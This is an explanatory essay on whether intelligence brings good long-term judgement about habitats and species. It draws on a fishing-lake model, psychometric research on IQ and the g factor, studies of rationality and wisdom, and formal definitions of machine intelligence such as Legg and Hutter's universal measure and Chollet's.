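# Intelligence and the long-term welfare of a habitat or species: definitions, mechanisms and evidence

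## What the question asks

Intelligence, in everyday use, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People have long ranked living things by intelligence and put themselves at the top. It is a separate question whether intelligence brings good judgement about a habitat, which means choosing actions that keep the habitat and the species living in it in good condition over the long term. Psychologists, philosophers, economists, ecologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have each worked on parts of this question.

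The question usually comes up as a puzzle about why humans, who score highest on their own tests of intelligence, are degrading their habitat. *Jane Goodall*, Walker's (2015) profile for Deutsche Welle, quotes the primatologist asking how "the most intellectual creature to ever walk on planet earth" could be destroying its only home. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) tracks nine "planetary boundaries", limits that scientists have set for processes that keep the Earth stable, and finds that human activity has breached seven. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* lists the seven: climate change, the integrity of the living world, nutrient flows, synthetic substances and other "novel entities", land use, fresh water and ocean acidity. Only the ozone layer and the global load of airborne particles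 remain within their limits.

The test scores need more careful interpretation because humans wrote the tests. The Harvard Gazette's *Human exceptionalism is at the root of the ecological crisis* (2025) reports a talk in which the primatologist Christine Webb said that other species are bound to look inferior "when you measure the world with a ruler made for humans." For people, the tests mostly measure general intelligence, the statistical factor behind the tendency of those who do well on one mental test to do well on others. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare them.

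Intelligence tests are also taken by individuals, whereas the damage comes from billions of people, firms and governments acting at once. In a column that called the environment the "ultimate intelligence test", the environmental writer Donella Meadows (1997) argued that people learn much more slowly as organisations than as individuals. Her example was the collapse of one ocean fishery after another. Individuals warned of every crash, and many fishermen saw it coming but kept fishing, while their trade organisations denied there was a problem. Here, "agent" means anything that perceives a situation and acts in it, such as a person, an animal, a company or an AI system. An agent made up of other agents can be more or less intelligent than its members.

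### Three readings

The question "Does intelligence imply good judgement about a habitat?" can be about definition, necessity or tendency. People often argue past one another because they have different versions of it in mind.

The question can be read as one about definition, namely whether the meaning of "intelligence" already includes judgement about the long-term welfare of a habitat or species. The science communicator Hank Green, in *Human Intelligence Created the Climate Crisis—But It's Also the Solution*, describes a cartoon of a weeping Earth with the caption "No intelligent species would destroy their own environment." If the caption is true by definition, no observation can count against it, and evidence of damage only shows that humans were never as intelligent as they supposed. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to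 General Intelligence*, defends a similar but more careful view, on which behaviour that endangers a species counts against its intelligence. Anyone who adopts such a definition still needs another word for the ability to design a trawler.

One reading of the question is whether enough intelligence necessarily produces good judgement, where the two are different things. The claim is then that any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to look after its habitat, whatever it wanted at first. One clear case of a highly intelligent agent that does not would refute this, but in practice a defender can always reply that the agent was not intelligent enough. To be worth testing, the claim needs a threshold for "sufficiently intelligent", or at least an account of why better reasoning would lead an agent to look after its habitat.

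On the more modest tendency reading, the question is whether more able agents have better judgement about habitats on average, which can be true despite many exceptions. Answering it requires measures of ability and judgement, and a population in which to compare them. The choice of population matters because a tendency might hold among the adults of one country but not between species or between AI systems. Even where the tendency holds, ability may not be the cause, since schooling or wealth could raise both ability and judgement.

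If the definition of intelligence includes good judgement, the claims of necessity and tendency are both trivially true. Otherwise, one can be true without the other. Taller people tend to weigh more, yet no height guarantees a given weight, so a tendency can exist without a necessity. Conversely, good judgement might be guaranteed only above a level of ability that no observed agent has reached. Greater ability among observed agents might then go with no better judgement, or with worse.

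### A lake and a fishing village

Protecting a habitat requires foreseeing the damage, caring about it, giving enough weight to the future, and acting effectively when others also use the habitat. Any one of these can be missing when the other three are present, as the hypothetical example of a lake shows.

Suppose that the lake can support at most 100 tonnes of fish and that ten households fish it. The fish are a renewable stock, meaning a resource that regrows, and that collapses if people take too much. A nearly empty lake regrows slowly because few fish remain to breed, and a nearly full one because food is short. A standard formula captures both effects. If the lake holds S tonnes at the start of a year, let the fish add

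0.4 × S × (1 − S/100) tonnes

before the households take their catch. At 50 tonnes the lake produces 10 tonnes a year, which is the most it can ever produce. If each household takes one tonne, the stock stays at 50 indefinitely. If each takes one and a half, the village removes 15 tonnes, the stock drops to 45, and the smaller stock regrows slightly less the next year. The decline then speeds up: about 40 tonnes remain after two years, 28 or 29 after four, 13 or 14 after six and 3 after seven. In the eighth year the nets can empty the lake and still not fill.

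The lake is also what economists call a common-pool resource. Many households can draw on it, it is hard to keep anyone out, and any fish one household catches is no longer available to the others.

The geographer Jared Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, sorted such failures differently. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try without success. Anticipating and perceiving both belong under foresight. Failing to try, which Diamond thought was perhaps the most common failure, covers several different cases. A group may not care, may be in too much of a hurry, or may consist of people who each wait for the others to act. These cases are worth separating because extra intelligence may not affect them all in the same way.

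**Foresight.** In the example, the village lands its full 15 tonnes for seven years running, so a household that judges the lake by its own catch gets no warning until the eighth. In a real lake, good and bad years would also hide the trend from anyone who tried to count the fish. When each year is only a little worse than the last, people's idea of a normal year declines with the stock. Diamond calls this "creeping normalcy", a phrase he borrows from politicians. The villagers empty the lake even if they love it, plan for their grandchildren and keep every agreement they make.

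**Caring.** In this version, a company replaces the village and leases the whole lake for seven years. It employs a biologist, who works out the figures above exactly. It has no rivals on the lake, and it plans decades ahead because it has a series of other lakes to lease afterwards. The company has foresight and patience, but the state of this lake after the lease is not one of its aims. Diamond describes international logging companies that lease land in one country, clear the rainforest and move on to the next, and he grants that they have judged their own interests correctly.

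**Discount rates.** People can foresee the loss of a habitat and care about it, yet still destroy it for a present benefit. Diamond writes that poor fishermen on tropical reefs use dynamite and cyanide, knowing that they are destroying their own livelihood, because their children need food today. People may also put the present first because money from fish sold now can earn interest. Economists express this preference as a discount rate, the percentage by which an agent values a benefit less for each year it is delayed. An agent with a high rate may sincerely value a living lake yet give almost no weight to having one in thirty years.

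**Acting when others use the lake too.** Suppose all ten households foresee the collapse, care about it and take the long view. One of them cuts its catch to one tonne a year, while the other nine keep taking one and a half as they wait for somebody to organise a limit. By the same formula, the lake still fails in the eighth year, and the careful household has caught half a tonne less each year. Knowing this, each household can reason that it may as well take the fish before a neighbour does. The village lacks an arrangement that all ten will keep, with some way of noticing who breaks it. Meadows pointed to a working example in the New England lobster fishery, which regulated itself early to keep lobsters available.

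Acting effectively also means acting in time. If the village stops fishing after the second year, one closed season brings the stock back to almost 50 tonnes. If it argues until the end of the seventh year, it needs ten closed seasons. Diamond describes a real case of delay. Someone illegally released 32 foxes in Tasmania, an Australian island state that previously had none. Environmentalists learned of it around March 2002 and begged the government to exterminate the foxes before the breeding season, which they expected to begin around July. The government debated and did not commit the money until around June.

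### Ability as power

None of the four requirements covers how good the villagers are at fishing, which strongly affects whether the fish survive. Suppose they have only hand lines and can catch at most eight tonnes a year. The stock then rises from 50 tonnes and settles at about 72. The lake is safe even if the villagers have no foresight, concern or patience and have agreed to nothing, because they cannot catch enough fish to deplete it. With nylon nets and sonar, the same villagers could catch 15 tonnes a year and empty it.

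The villagers can also use the sonar that finds the last shoal to count the fish and work out when to stop fishing. With enough skill, they could breed young fish in tanks and restock the lake. Some damage cannot be repaired without that kind of ability. Diamond notes that Montana spends heavily on fighting introduced weeds and mostly fails, even though people there see the problem. Leafy spurge has roots 20 feet deep, and the chemicals that kill weeds of this kind can cost $800 a gallon.

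In his reply to the cartoon, Green argues that humans caused climate change by being extremely smart. They burned coal to grow more food, heat homes and power refrigerators, and he thinks the same talent for solving problems can replace the coal. He cites the United Kingdom, where carbon dioxide emissions have fallen to their lowest level since 1879. His argument is an opinion about what people can do, and he says they have been greedy and short-sighted about doing it.

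A habitat in good condition does not prove that the agents living in it have good judgement, since they may only lack the means to damage it, as in the hand-line village. Anyone who compares humans with other animals, or a strong AI system with a weak one, has to allow for this.

### Whose welfare

The question covers the welfare of habitats and of species, which can conflict with each other and with the welfare of the individual creatures involved. An individual's welfare is its health and how its life feels to it. A group, such as a village or a shoal, does well when its members do well together. A species has no feelings of its own. It does well when it has the numbers, range and genetic variety to persist. A habitat does well when its water, soil and living community keep working and can recover from a shock. One action often helps all of these, such as keeping sewage out of a lake.

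What benefits one person, group, species or habitat often harms another. A family with debts is better off landing an extra half tonne of fish this year, though the village suffers if every family does the same. Stocking the lake with a fast-growing foreign carp might feed the village better for generations, but the carp might wipe out a native trout that lives nowhere else. The villagers could poison the carp to save the trout, killing thousands of individual fish for the sake of a species. A strict ban on catching trout could also harm the lake if the trout multiplied for a while and ate most of its insects and small fish. Even "good for humans" is ambiguous, because closing the lake to protect a river that supplies millions of people downstream could ruin the village.

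Conservation managers face these conflicts in practice. Lynch, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit value trade-offs in conservation*, describe a programme on Lord Howe Island, off the east coast of Australia, that set out in 2019 to eradicate rodents so that an endangered stick insect could return. The rodents suffered after eating bait that contained a slow-acting poison. In Yellowstone National Park, managers brought back grey wolves in 1995. The wolf population grew quickly, but the reintroduction led to injury, stress and death among the animals the wolves hunted and some of the relocated wolves. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the reintroduction might never have gone ahead if managers had put the welfare of individual animals first. They want managers to state openly which values they rank highest, because a small change in the ranking can reverse a decision.

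Philosophers disagree about the ranking. Sebo's *Are individuals or ecological wholes what matter?* contrasts individualists, who give moral priority to single beings, with ecocentrists, who give it to species and ecosystems. Good judgement about a habitat, as defined above, concerns the habitat and its species, so the baiting on Lord Howe Island was good judgement if it leaves the island's native life in better condition in the long term. Someone who opposed the baiting for the rodents' sake might have predicted its consequences just as accurately.

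## How intelligence is defined and tested in people

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, so there is no standard definition to show whether it includes good judgement. They have still measured intelligence for more than a century, and the tests have shaped what the word means.

### Measuring without an agreed definition

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading researchers on what intelligence is. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, most of them equated it with one or more specific abilities, such as abstract thinking, while others stressed the ability to adapt or to learn. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Colvin preferred to define intelligence as the capacity to learn, partly because "adaptation to environment" would also cover the instincts of ants and wasps, and Thorndike defined it as the power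 to respond well "from the point of view of truth or fact".

Thorndike cared more about what a test score could predict. He expected a 12-year-old boy's score to predict his book-learning rather accurately, his thinking about the crops he grew or the machine he tended less accurately, and his dealings with people perhaps less accurately still. Colvin also wanted a test of character, and thought that whoever devised a good one would deserve a higher place than Alfred Binet, who had produced the first standard intelligence test with Théodore Simon in 1905.

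In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring proposed a way to study intelligence without an agreed definition. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*. He meant this as a starting point that further research would extend, and he wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, because "intelligence" ordinarily means much more. Boring compared tested intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that use that power. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, and he took this to imply only that they had needed longer to learn their profession.

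The American psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the nearest thing to a consensus statement, *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994). It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. Of the 131 researchers she invited to sign, 100 replied in time and 52 signed. Only seven of those who refused said that the text did not represent the mainstream. Gottfredson was responding to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and American society. Her text also allowed that genes might contribute to average differences between racial groups, a view that mainstream scientists now reject.

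Her definition includes planning, which a village needs to foresee the collapse of its fishery, but not concern for the fish. The signatories agreed that intelligence tests do not measure character and are not meant to.

Researchers have continued to disagree since the statement. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), three prominent researchers gave three different answers. Richard Haier, who studies intelligence and the brain, was not troubled by this. He pointed out that definitions of "atom" and "gene" have also changed as scientists learned more, and that a working agreement has supported a hundred years of research.

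### From test scores to a general factor

Measuring intelligence starts with correlations between test scores. A correlation of 1 means that people's scores on two tests line up exactly, and a correlation of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.6 therefore accounts for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the variation, although Boring took a correlation of this size to mean that an ability was 60 per cent intelligence.

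Suppose that a thousand adults take four tests, with these invented but realistic results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Shape puzzles | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Digit recall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Every correlation in the table is positive. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe it as a robust finding across practically all intelligence tests. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that every test measures the same general factor, which he called g, plus something specific to that test.

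If Spearman's model is right, each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. The loadings can be calculated from the table. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and shape puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between those two tests, gives the square of vocabulary's loading (0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6), so the loading is about 0.77. The same method gives about 0.77 for arithmetic and shape puzzles and about 0.52 for digit recall. Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces the table, since 0.77 × 0.77 is about 0.6 and 0.77 × 0.52 is about 0.4. Four loadings are therefore enough to reproduce all six correlations, which would not be true of every table.

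The average of the squared loadings is the share of all the variation in scores that g accounts for, here about 52 per cent. For real test batteries, *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a range of 41 to 64 per cent.

Real tables are also less tidy. If the adults took a reading test with the same loading as vocabulary, the model would predict a correlation of 0.6 between the two tests. Researchers would probably find a higher one, say 0.75, because both tests use words. They account for the excess with a "group factor" for verbal ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges the factors in a hierarchy. It has dozens of narrow skills, such as spelling or mental rotation, at the bottom. The next level consists of broad abilities, including acquired knowledge, short-term memory and fluid reasoning (solving new problems without relying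 on prior learning). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the hierarchy has g at the top to account for this.

An IQ score summarizes a person's results on such a battery. The tester combines the results, compares them with those of other people of the same age and puts them on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ is therefore a ranking relative to other people, not an amount measured in units, like length or temperature.

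### A real ability or an index

It is tempting to conclude from the table that everybody has some amount of a single thing, g, which helps with all four tests. The same table can arise without any such thing. Suppose that the mind contains twenty independent processes, that people vary equally in each, and that every test score is the sum of ten of them:

| Processes | Tests that use them |
|---|---|
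| 4 | Vocabulary, arithmetic, shape puzzles |
| 2 | Vocabulary, arithmetic, digit recall |
| 2 | Vocabulary, shape puzzles, digit recall |
| 2 | Arithmetic, shape puzzles, digit recall |
| 10 | One test each: 4 for digit recall, 2 for each of the others |

Vocabulary and arithmetic share six of their ten processes, so they correlate at 0.6. Digit recall shares four with each of the other tests, so it correlates with them at 0.4. All six correlations match, so a statistician would extract exactly the same general factor, even though no process contributes to all four tests.

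The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a model of this kind in 1916, and Kovacs and Conway have developed the idea into "process-overlap theory". They propose that executive processes, such as holding attention on a task and ignoring distractions, are used in many tests, whereas verbal or spatial processes are used in only a few. The executive processes act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of a question will fail it whether it involves words or shapes, but a person can concentrate well and still not know what a rare word means.

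The bottleneck would explain why tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability, which a simple single-ability account does not predict. Few of these people are short of attention, so their results depend more on their particular strengths. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* offers some experimental support for the bottleneck. Giving people an extra task that occupied their executive processes lowered their scores on a reasoning test, while an extra task that occupied only their memory for sounds or images did not. However, according to the same article, tasks that require people to relate several items to one another predict reasoning much better than standard tests of executive control do, so the theory still needs to specify which processes matter.

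Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which summarizes income, education and similar measures but does not cause them. On their view, g likewise summarizes abilities and causes nothing. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held instead that g is a source of the differences in performance. Not everyone thinks the two views are far apart. One reply is titled *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

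Factor analysis cannot show whether g is a single ability that people bring to every problem or an index of test performance, because it would find a general factor either way. It also finds general factors in measures of personality, job satisfaction and physical ability. If g is a single ability, it should help somewhat with judging the state of a lake. If it is an index, whether people with higher scores judge the lake better depends on whether that task uses the same processes as the tests. Finding that out would require studying people who look after lakes.

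### Checking the tests against life

Sternberg (2021), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, calls Boring's definition circular, since psychologists design the tests to measure intelligence and then define intelligence as whatever the tests measure. He adds that it favours whatever is easy to measure, and that it holds back new tests, because researchers judge them by their agreement with the old ones. Terman (1921), one of the contributors to *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence solely by one scale and called for a continued search for "useful outside criteria".

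Researchers most often check intelligence tests against school results. Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts educational achievement pretty well* (2019) quotes a study that followed more than 70,000 English children. Their g at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in their exam results at 16. If both measures follow bell curves, about 80 per cent of the children in the upper half for g were also in the upper half for exams, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In mathematics, g accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in results, compared with 18 per cent in art and design. Girls did better than boys in every subject except physics despite having no advantage in g, so something else also affected the results.

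Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, put the usual correlation with school achievement lower, at around 0.5, and doubt that it proves much. Test designers have long based their questions on the knowledge and reasoning that schools teach, so an IQ test and a school exam may be two versions of the same test. Richardson and Norgate contrast IQ tests with a column of mercury, which doctors accept as a measure of blood pressure because they understand how the pressure moves it. Psychologists cannot explain in the same way how differences in the mind produce differences in IQ.

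Job performance looks more independent, and estimates of its correlation with mental ability have fallen sharply. A widely cited 1998 analysis gave 0.51. A 2022 re-examination of twentieth-century data lowered that to 0.31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, found 0.22. At 0.22, about 57 per cent of people in the upper half for ability would be in the upper half for performance, compared with 67 per cent at 0.51.

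Much of the disagreement is about statistical corrections. The raw correlation in the 2023 analysis was only 0.16. Supervisors' ratings measure job performance unreliably, which makes any real correlation look weaker. If two supervisors' ratings of the same staff correlate at 0.5, the standard correction divides the raw figure by the square root of 0.5, which turns 0.16 into 0.23. Researchers may also correct for the narrow range of ability left after employers turn away low scorers. Ones and Viswesvaran, in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, defend that correction where the 2022 re-examination had questioned it. Richardson and Norgate object more to the ratings themselves. They cite a study of salespeople whose mental ability correlated at 0.40 with their supervisors' ratings but at 0.04 with their actual sales.

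Defenders of the tests can accept much of this criticism and still point out that IQ predicts a wide range of outcomes. Strenze (2007), who combined studies that followed people over time, found it a powerful predictor of education, occupation and income, though not an overwhelming one. This is good evidence that the scores carry information, but it doesn't show what they measure, since parents' wealth also predicts how well children do. These outcomes also don't measure the condition of a habitat. Success at work may even involve damaging one, as when a supervisor gives a logging manager an excellent rating for clearing a forest ahead of schedule.

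### The rise in IQ scores

Average scores rose steeply in the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the New Zealand researcher who documented it. Sternberg puts the gain at roughly 30 points, or two standard deviations, in every country studied. Test publishers periodically reset the average to 100, so the rise shows up only when people from different years take the same test or researchers convert their scores to a common scale.

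The average Dutch score on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns, rose from 80 in 1952 to 100 in 1982 when both years are scored on the same scale. In his contribution to Haier and colleagues, Flynn argued that the Dutch had changed their minds about which mental problems were worth learning to solve, and that the test reflects the kind of logic that schools teach. He rejected the literal reading of the scores, which would mean that about a quarter of the Dutch in 1952 had an IQ below 70, a threshold psychologists have used for intellectual disability. When the average is 100, only about 3 per cent of people score below 70.

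The rise was too fast for genetic change, so it shows that living conditions can greatly affect test scores. It also shows that people got better at the abstract reasoning in the tests. It is harder to establish whether they became more intelligent in a broader sense. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared Austrians who took the same tests in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that scores rose while the correlations between the tests weakened. People may have been improving at separate skills rather than in general ability.

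Environmental damage grew during the same century that test scores rose. This is weak evidence that intelligence fails to protect habitats, because population, wealth and machinery also grew. But it counts against any claim that better scores on abstract puzzles are enough to protect them.

### Rationality and wise reasoning

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who studies reasoning, argued in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009) that IQ tests leave out rational thinking, by which he meant holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. An IQ test presents a clear problem and tells people to do their best. In daily life, even people with plenty of mental capacity may fail to notice that their quick answer could be wrong, and may not know the tools, such as basic probability, needed to correct it.

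Stanovich and his colleague Richard West tested this in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), using American students' scores on the SAT, a university entrance exam, as a stand-in for IQ. Many well-known biases had almost no correlation with the scores. High scorers were about as likely as others to let money already spent influence a decision, to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and to change their choice when the same options were worded differently. In many of these experiments each student saw only one version of a problem, so they had no cue that consistency mattered. But higher scorers did better on some tasks, such as judging whether an argument was logically valid when its conclusion was hard to believe.

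Near-zero correlations among students may understate the link with intelligence, because universities, like employers, select for ability and so narrow its range. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many kinds of reasoning task into one long test, described in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Total scores correlated with mental ability at about 0.7, which suggests that rational thinking as a whole is considerably related to intelligence. The large exception is "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence less critically when it favours one's own side, which is nearly unrelated to intelligence and can affect what people believe about the climate.

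Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, has studied "wise reasoning", which is closer to the everyday idea of good judgement. He and his colleagues give people accounts of social conflicts and ask how events might unfold. Raters who do not know the participants then score the answers for admitting the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's points of view, expecting that circumstances may change and looking for a compromise, among other things. In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), his team found that these scores were at most weakly related to intelligence. Wise reasoning, unlike intelligence, was associated with greater satisfaction with life and better relationships.

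Grossmann and Ethan Kross also found, in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), that people reason more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own. The gap closed when people considered their own trouble as an outsider would. Sternberg, who would include wisdom in the definition of intelligence, similarly writes that a person who is wise at work may be a fool at home. If judgement varies this much within one person, a single score would poorly predict how that person will treat a lake. The conflicts Grossmann studied are also between people who can speak for themselves, unlike fish and future generations.

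## How intelligence is defined for machines

An intelligence test can be short because people's abilities are correlated. Someone who solves unfamiliar shape puzzles well can usually also follow an argument or learn a trade, so the puzzles help estimate many abilities that the test doesn't measure directly. A machine's abilities aren't necessarily correlated, so researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed their own definitions. Some measure results, others measure how efficiently a system learns, and one uses the psychologists' list of abilities. Almost all of them leave the choice of goals to someone else.

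### Why tests made for people mislead

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could also be applied to other tasks. A chess program needs no such ability. As Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the intelligence behind it belongs to the researchers who wrote it. Legg and Hutter (2007) similarly argued in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it.

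IQ tests have the same weakness. Legg and Hutter thought that a computer with only separate procedures for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ while being next to useless at anything else. An IQ also depends on a peer group. Machines have no stable peer group, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing the distribution.

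In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge, conversing by text, could tell a machine from a person. The result depends heavily on the judge. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed the test because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

### Reaching goals in many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what ten existing definitions of human intelligence had in common and concluded that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The ten definitions implied that an intelligent agent has some goal but did not specify which one, and Legg and Hutter's definition does not specify it either.

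In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Rewards replace instructions in words, which some agents can't understand, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it.

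The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count more. The sum, Υ (upsilon), lies between 0 and 1.

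Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so some weighting is unavoidable. Legg and Hutter based their weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complex formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an IQ tester would mark 58 wrong.

The lake from the opening section shows how the sum works. Suppose E held only two environments. One is a simple game that rewards the agent for making a different move from its last one. The other is the lake, which holds 50 tonnes of fish at the start of a seven-year lease and rewards the agent for every tonne it lands. Suppose the shortest program is 2 bits long for the game and 4 bits for the lake, although real programs would be much longer. The game's weight is then 2^(−2), or 1/4, and the lake's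 is 2^(−4), or 1/16.

An agent can land at most 120 tonnes of fish in seven years. The stock grows fastest at 50 tonnes, so the best plan is to take only the yearly growth of 10 tonnes for six years, then land the entire stock of 60 tonnes in the seventh. If 120 tonnes earns the full reward of 1, an agent that takes 10 tonnes every year lands 70 tonnes and earns 0.58, but leaves as many fish in the lake as there were at the start.

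| Agent | Reward in the game | Reward at the lake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game perfectly, empties the lake in the last year | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Plays the game perfectly, takes 10 tonnes every year | 1 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Cannot play the game, empties the lake in the last year | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

The agent that can only fish scores poorly, as Deep Blue would. Of the two all-rounders, the one that empties the lake scores higher than the careful one. Foresight still improves the score, since an agent that emptied the lake in the first year would land 60 tonnes and receive a reward of only 0.5. But the empty lake at the end doesn't lower the winner's score, because no reward depends on it.

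Now suppose the lease pays for the fish still alive when it ends. The best plan is then to leave the lake alone, which would bring the stock to about 96 tonnes. The full set E contains both leases, since it contains every payment scheme that a computer could carry out within the limit on total reward. An agent with a very high score would probably restore or empty the lake equally well, depending on its lease.

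The environment also determines how much the future counts. Legg and Hutter considered giving the agent a discount rate but rejected the idea, because an agent that discounts by 5 per cent a turn plans only about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks need longer. They capped the total reward instead, which leaves the timing of rewards to the environment. Of the four things that protecting a habitat requires, the agent therefore supplies foresight and effective action, and the task determines caring and patience.

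### What the score depends on

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate a real agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness, which is useful even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. A practical test could run an agent through a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and did not consider the task straightforward.

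The choice of programming language, which theorists call the reference machine, is more troublesome. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, and each extra bit halves the weight. In the example, a language that needed 1 bit to describe the lake and 10 to describe the game would raise the score of the agent that knows only fishing from 0.06 to 0.50, ahead of the careful all-rounder at 0.29.

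Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any behaviour a computer can produce, even doing nothing, there is a language in which that behaviour scores as close to the maximum as one likes. Such a language gives a very large weight to an environment that permanently stops giving rewards once an agent departs from the chosen behaviour. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score in its own language but can score close to the minimum in another. Leike and Hutter call the score, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

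They regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, but the attempt they discuss to identify a natural one failed. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would matter little for highly intelligent machines, which is plausible, but they did not prove it. Someone could also pick a language in which the shortest programs describe environments that reward full lakes. Careful agents would then score highest, but only because the person choosing the language had already decided that full lakes matter.

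*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The simplest prediction can be wrong, as in the fishing village, where seven equal catches suggest an eighth but the lake fails in the eighth year. Legg and Hutter accept such results. In their example, a questioner gives a player a $10 note for each "Yes", then shoots the player for the thirteenth. They hold that "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

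### Learning from little

An agent could score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure by using a huge table of precomputed answers, and they do not object to this. François Chollet thinks that results alone cannot show intelligence, because developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) connects Chollet's definition with a much older one by the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity".

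On Chollet's definition, if two programs reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less built-in knowledge (its priors) and less training data (its experience). Suppose two programs learn to forecast fish stocks in unfamiliar lakes with the same accuracy. One started with the growth formula for the lake and processed a million catch records, while the other started without the formula and learned from two hundred records. The second program is more intelligent. Chollet also considers generalisation difficulty, which is how far the test departs from what the system's training prepared it for. Forecasting a lake much like those in the records earns little credit, whereas forecasting the regrowth of a forest from the same records would earn far more.

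Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to test for this kind of intelligence. Its grid puzzles require only basic knowledge close to what people are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence amounts to nothing more.

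Chollet's definition is as neutral about goals as Legg and Hutter's. Whoever sets the tasks decides what counts as skill. A system that learned to strip a reef of fish would get the same credit as one that learned equally fast to restore the reef. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals, and does not settle whether general intelligence requires more than doing well on assigned tasks.

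### Adapting with too little

In a 1995 definition that Legg and Hutter quote, the computer scientist Pei Wang describes intelligence as an agent's ability to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. Anyone who manages a real lake is in this position, because fish are hard to count and the fishing season opens before the count is finished. AIXI seems not to meet this definition, since it would need unlimited computing power.

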